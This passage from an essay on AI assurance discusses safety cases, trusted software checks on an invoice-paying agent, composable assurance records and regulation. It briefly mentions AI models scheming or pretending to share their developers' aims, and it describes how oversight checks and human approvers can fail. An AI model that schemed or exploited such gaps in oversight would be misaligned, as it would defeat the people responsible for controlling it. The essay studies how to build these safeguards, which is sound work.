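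The invoice company could do the same with a short conventional program that holds the only key to its bank account. The program might refuse any payment above £5,000, any payment after the twentieth that day, and any payment to an account that an employee has not confirmed by phone. The company could then lose at most £100,000 a day through the agent, however badly the model behaved. (It would need another route for large bills.)

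This claim about the whole system follows from evidence about one component and how it connects to the others. It holds as long as the program works and the agent has no other way to reach the money, even if the company replaces the model. People who stress the limits of component checks can undervalue such evidence, which is easy to reuse and does not depend on predicting what the model will do.

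But the program cannot check whether the goods arrived or whether the employee made the phone call. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as the main difficulty with trusted checks, because many checks need information about the world that only another AI system can supply. In a self-driving car, a program can easily check that a planned path avoids every object on the car's map, but if the AI that draws the map has missed a pedestrian, the program will approve a path through that person. A simple emergency brake with its own radar does not depend on that AI, but it brakes abruptly and may do so when there is no danger.

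Extra sensors do not necessarily help. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then several times as "other", then as a bicycle, as it prioritized one sensor after another, and it never established where she was heading.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a second AI system between the main one and the final trusted check. It is meant to catch many problems early, so that the crude final check seldom has to act. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which a limiting system tries to correct the reactor before the shutdown system has to stop it. Bloomfield and Rushby do not assume that the two AI systems fail independently, since they see no feasible way to confirm that. They claim only that the second system makes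 the final check act less often, which engineers can test by counting how often it acts with and without the second system.

They also doubt that human review adds much by itself, because people tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. If the invoice agent makes only one wrong proposal in 1,000, the approver may stop looking closely. The company can check whether this is happening by mixing in some false invoices and counting how many the approver rejects.

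Assurance is easiest for a product with one job. A company can list the ways paying invoices might go wrong, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby think that checks of this kind may be inadequate for the most capable general systems, and would rely more on detecting harm early and recovering from it. They acknowledge that this won't work for irreversible harm.

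They accept that their standard is stricter than many products need. If the payment program limits the damage, the company may be content with one wrong payment in 10,000, and ordinary statistical testing can support a claim that errors are that rare. The test cases must resemble the company's real invoices, including the rare and difficult ones. Standard AI benchmarks do not meet this condition.

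### Safety cases for AI

A safety case has to connect what engineers have measured with what the company wants to claim. Suppose the model read 99.5 per cent of test invoices correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask what useful claim this supports. To claim that payments go only to accounts that suppliers own, the company also needs evidence about the register, the phone calls and the payment program, and an explanation of why all this evidence together is enough.

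Since 2024, several researchers have drafted safety cases for the most advanced AI models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the idea in their safety frameworks. Many of these drafts justify the method by its record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the drafts leave out much of what those industries do. A typical draft argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests did not reveal a dangerous ability. In aviation, they write, an engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are one part of the argument for its safety.

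Feakins and colleagues want developers to start with a list of hazards and log how they deal with each one, from early design until they retire the system. Developers should first try to remove the hazard. If they cannot, they should make it less likely or less harmful, and a named person should then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For instance, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that a training method reduced scheming by models from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Under this approach, someone would have to take responsibility for the remaining scheming and explain why it was acceptable.

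The criticism applies more to some safety cases than to others. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters how carefully its developers made their decisions. Good tests at release may be enough, as long as nobody later gives the model tools that change what it can do. Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to base the safety argument on safeguards instead, and test results from one moment are then much weaker evidence. Some of the researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise already discuss steps during development, though briefly.

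Their example also has a gap. It supports the claim that an AI system will not have a catastrophic impact with evidence about two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Even perfect control of both would establish the claim only if there were no other route to catastrophe. The example is meant to illustrate the form of an argument, but a real safety case of that form would need a separate argument that its list of hazards was sufficiently complete.

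Others doubt that developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Safety engineers worry similarly about "paper safety", in which a company decides first and writes the argument afterwards. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. That is a fair answer in principle, but a company under pressure to release a product can still fill a log with reassuring entries.

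### Computing a safety case from its parts

AI products change too often for people to rewrite a long safety case each time, so Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes having software assemble it from standard records. Each record gives one property of one component, such as a model's accuracy under attack, with its value and the method and conditions of measurement. A digital fingerprint ties the record to the exact version of the component's file. Rules then combine the records into claims about the product, and the software blocks a release if a claim falls short of the company's policy.

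In the main example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate. The company adds 2,000 documents that are 80 per cent accurate, and the software computes a new figure:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The average is correct for the documents, but users care about the answers. If 70 per cent of their questions concern the new documents, the material used to answer them all will be only about 84.5 per cent accurate overall.

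Another rule covers two models that vote. They score 0.8 and 0.6 for resisting attacks, and Zhao suggests that a conservative score for the pair might be the lower one, 0.6. But the pair can do worse than that. If it gets a case right only when both models do, and they fail on different cases, it will be right only 40 per cent of the time. As with layers of protection, the separate scores do not show how much the failures overlap.

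Zhao chose these rules as examples and allows for others, so better ones could replace them. The case study illustrates the method with invented figures and does not test whether the method would prevent harm in a working product. The records would still be useful, because they would stop a company from unknowingly relying on a test of an earlier version of the model.

The scheme also saves work after an update. The software marks the component that changed, follows the recorded links to everything that depends on it, and checks only those parts again. This works if the links are complete. Suppose the invoice company changes how it handles emails about bank accounts. If nobody recorded that the green tick depends on those emails, the software will keep the old evidence for the tick and report no problem. In the same way, the software could miss updates to an agent's memory and prompts that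 are unsafe only in combination.

Performance can also decline when no component has changed. In Zhao's example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent because users have begun asking about subjects that the documents cover poorly. The product's policy sets a limit of 3 per cent and calls for restoring the previous version if errors exceed 4 per cent. Monitoring would detect the change, but the previous version might do no better, since users would still be asking about those subjects.

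### What developers and governments require

The leading AI companies have all published safety frameworks, which deal mainly with the model. They list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will add if a model develops them. Anthropic calls its categories AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind calls its categories Critical Capability Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare them with the safety integrity levels that engineers use in other industries. In those industries, a risk assessment of the product determines how much protection it needs. An industry standard usually defines the levels, whereas the AI companies define their own under voluntary commitments.

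The frameworks give less detail about how the companies look for hazards. According to Mylius, the versions available in 2025 mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but described no systematic method. A company may do more than it publishes, but outsiders who read only the framework can't judge whether the list of dangerous abilities is complete.

The European Union's AI law of 2024 sets requirements at several levels. It sorts uses of AI into four classes of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, so a deployed system's requirements depend on its use. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must evaluate the models, test them against attacks, and assess and reduce the risks. They also have duties as organisations, such as protecting their systems from intruders and reporting serious incidents to the European Commission. They may follow a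 code of practice to show that they comply. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer the law to set goals and require each developer to argue that its system meets them. They say other industries moved this way after learning that assurance must address the hazards of a particular system in a particular place.

Feakins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that developers of the most advanced AI still had no established standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. In the United States, an October 2023 executive order required the national standards institute to write guidelines for safe AI, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025. By contrast, British regulations have required operators of offshore oil and gas installations to produce safety cases since 1992.

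Little of this would help the invoice company directly. The model's developer looks for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, and it does not know how the company confirms a change of bank account or how many invoices its approver handles in a day. The company has to analyse the hazards in its own process, because nobody else has that information.

### Updates and commercial pressure

A good safety record may become much weaker evidence when a system changes. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers can predict future performance from past performance only if future conditions resemble past ones, so they have to account for software updates and changes in the system's surroundings. If the invoice agent has made 100,000 correct payments with one model, that record is weaker evidence of how it will perform with a new one. The limit in the payment program still applies, so the company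 can concentrate on testing how well the new model and the approver work together.

A change to a system may also leave people's understanding of it out of date. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke filled the cabin. By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, the pilots knew earlier versions of the aircraft, in which the cabin air came from the right engine. They concluded that the right engine was at fault and shut it down, although several instruments correctly pointed to the left. The left engine then failed and 47 people died. A new AI model could mislead an experienced approver in a similar way, for instance if the old model flagged every changed account and the new one flags only those that seem suspicious.

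Frequent releases put pressure on assurance. Zhao argues that a certification process that takes several years is untenable for companies that release new models every week or even every day. Zhao takes that schedule as fixed and looks for a form of assurance that fits it, but companies could also release fewer versions. Cost adds to the pressure. Bloomfield and Rushby report that, for the most critical aircraft software, assurance typically costs more than development.

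A company that buys an agent to save labour will face similar pressure. Suppose the approver handles 240 invoices in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. Nothing goes wrong for a year, so the manager doubles the daily number, and the approver stops phoning suppliers who seem familiar. This is what Rasmussen called migration, and the model and the payment program would still pass all their tests after it happened.

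Bloomfield and Rushby recommend watching for such changes with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the smaller claims in a safety case still hold. A self-driving car might record how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian, even if it never hits one. The invoice company could record the time spent on each approval and how many new accounts received money without a phone call. If any new account did, the company's safety case is no longer true, even if nobody has stolen anything.

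Overrides are worth counting too. Tetteh and colleagues' tool will not export a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a written reason, which it stores. One override may be sensible, but a growing number would be a sign that people have started to treat the check as a formality, as NASA's managers probably did with their thousands of waivers.

Somebody then has to act on the numbers, and the people who understand a product best often work for the company that sells it. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI developers to scrutinise their own systems, with public disclosure and debate as a check. They cite American aviation, where the regulator relies on engineers inside the industry because only they know enough of the details. They think this has mostly worked well, but concede that it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX.
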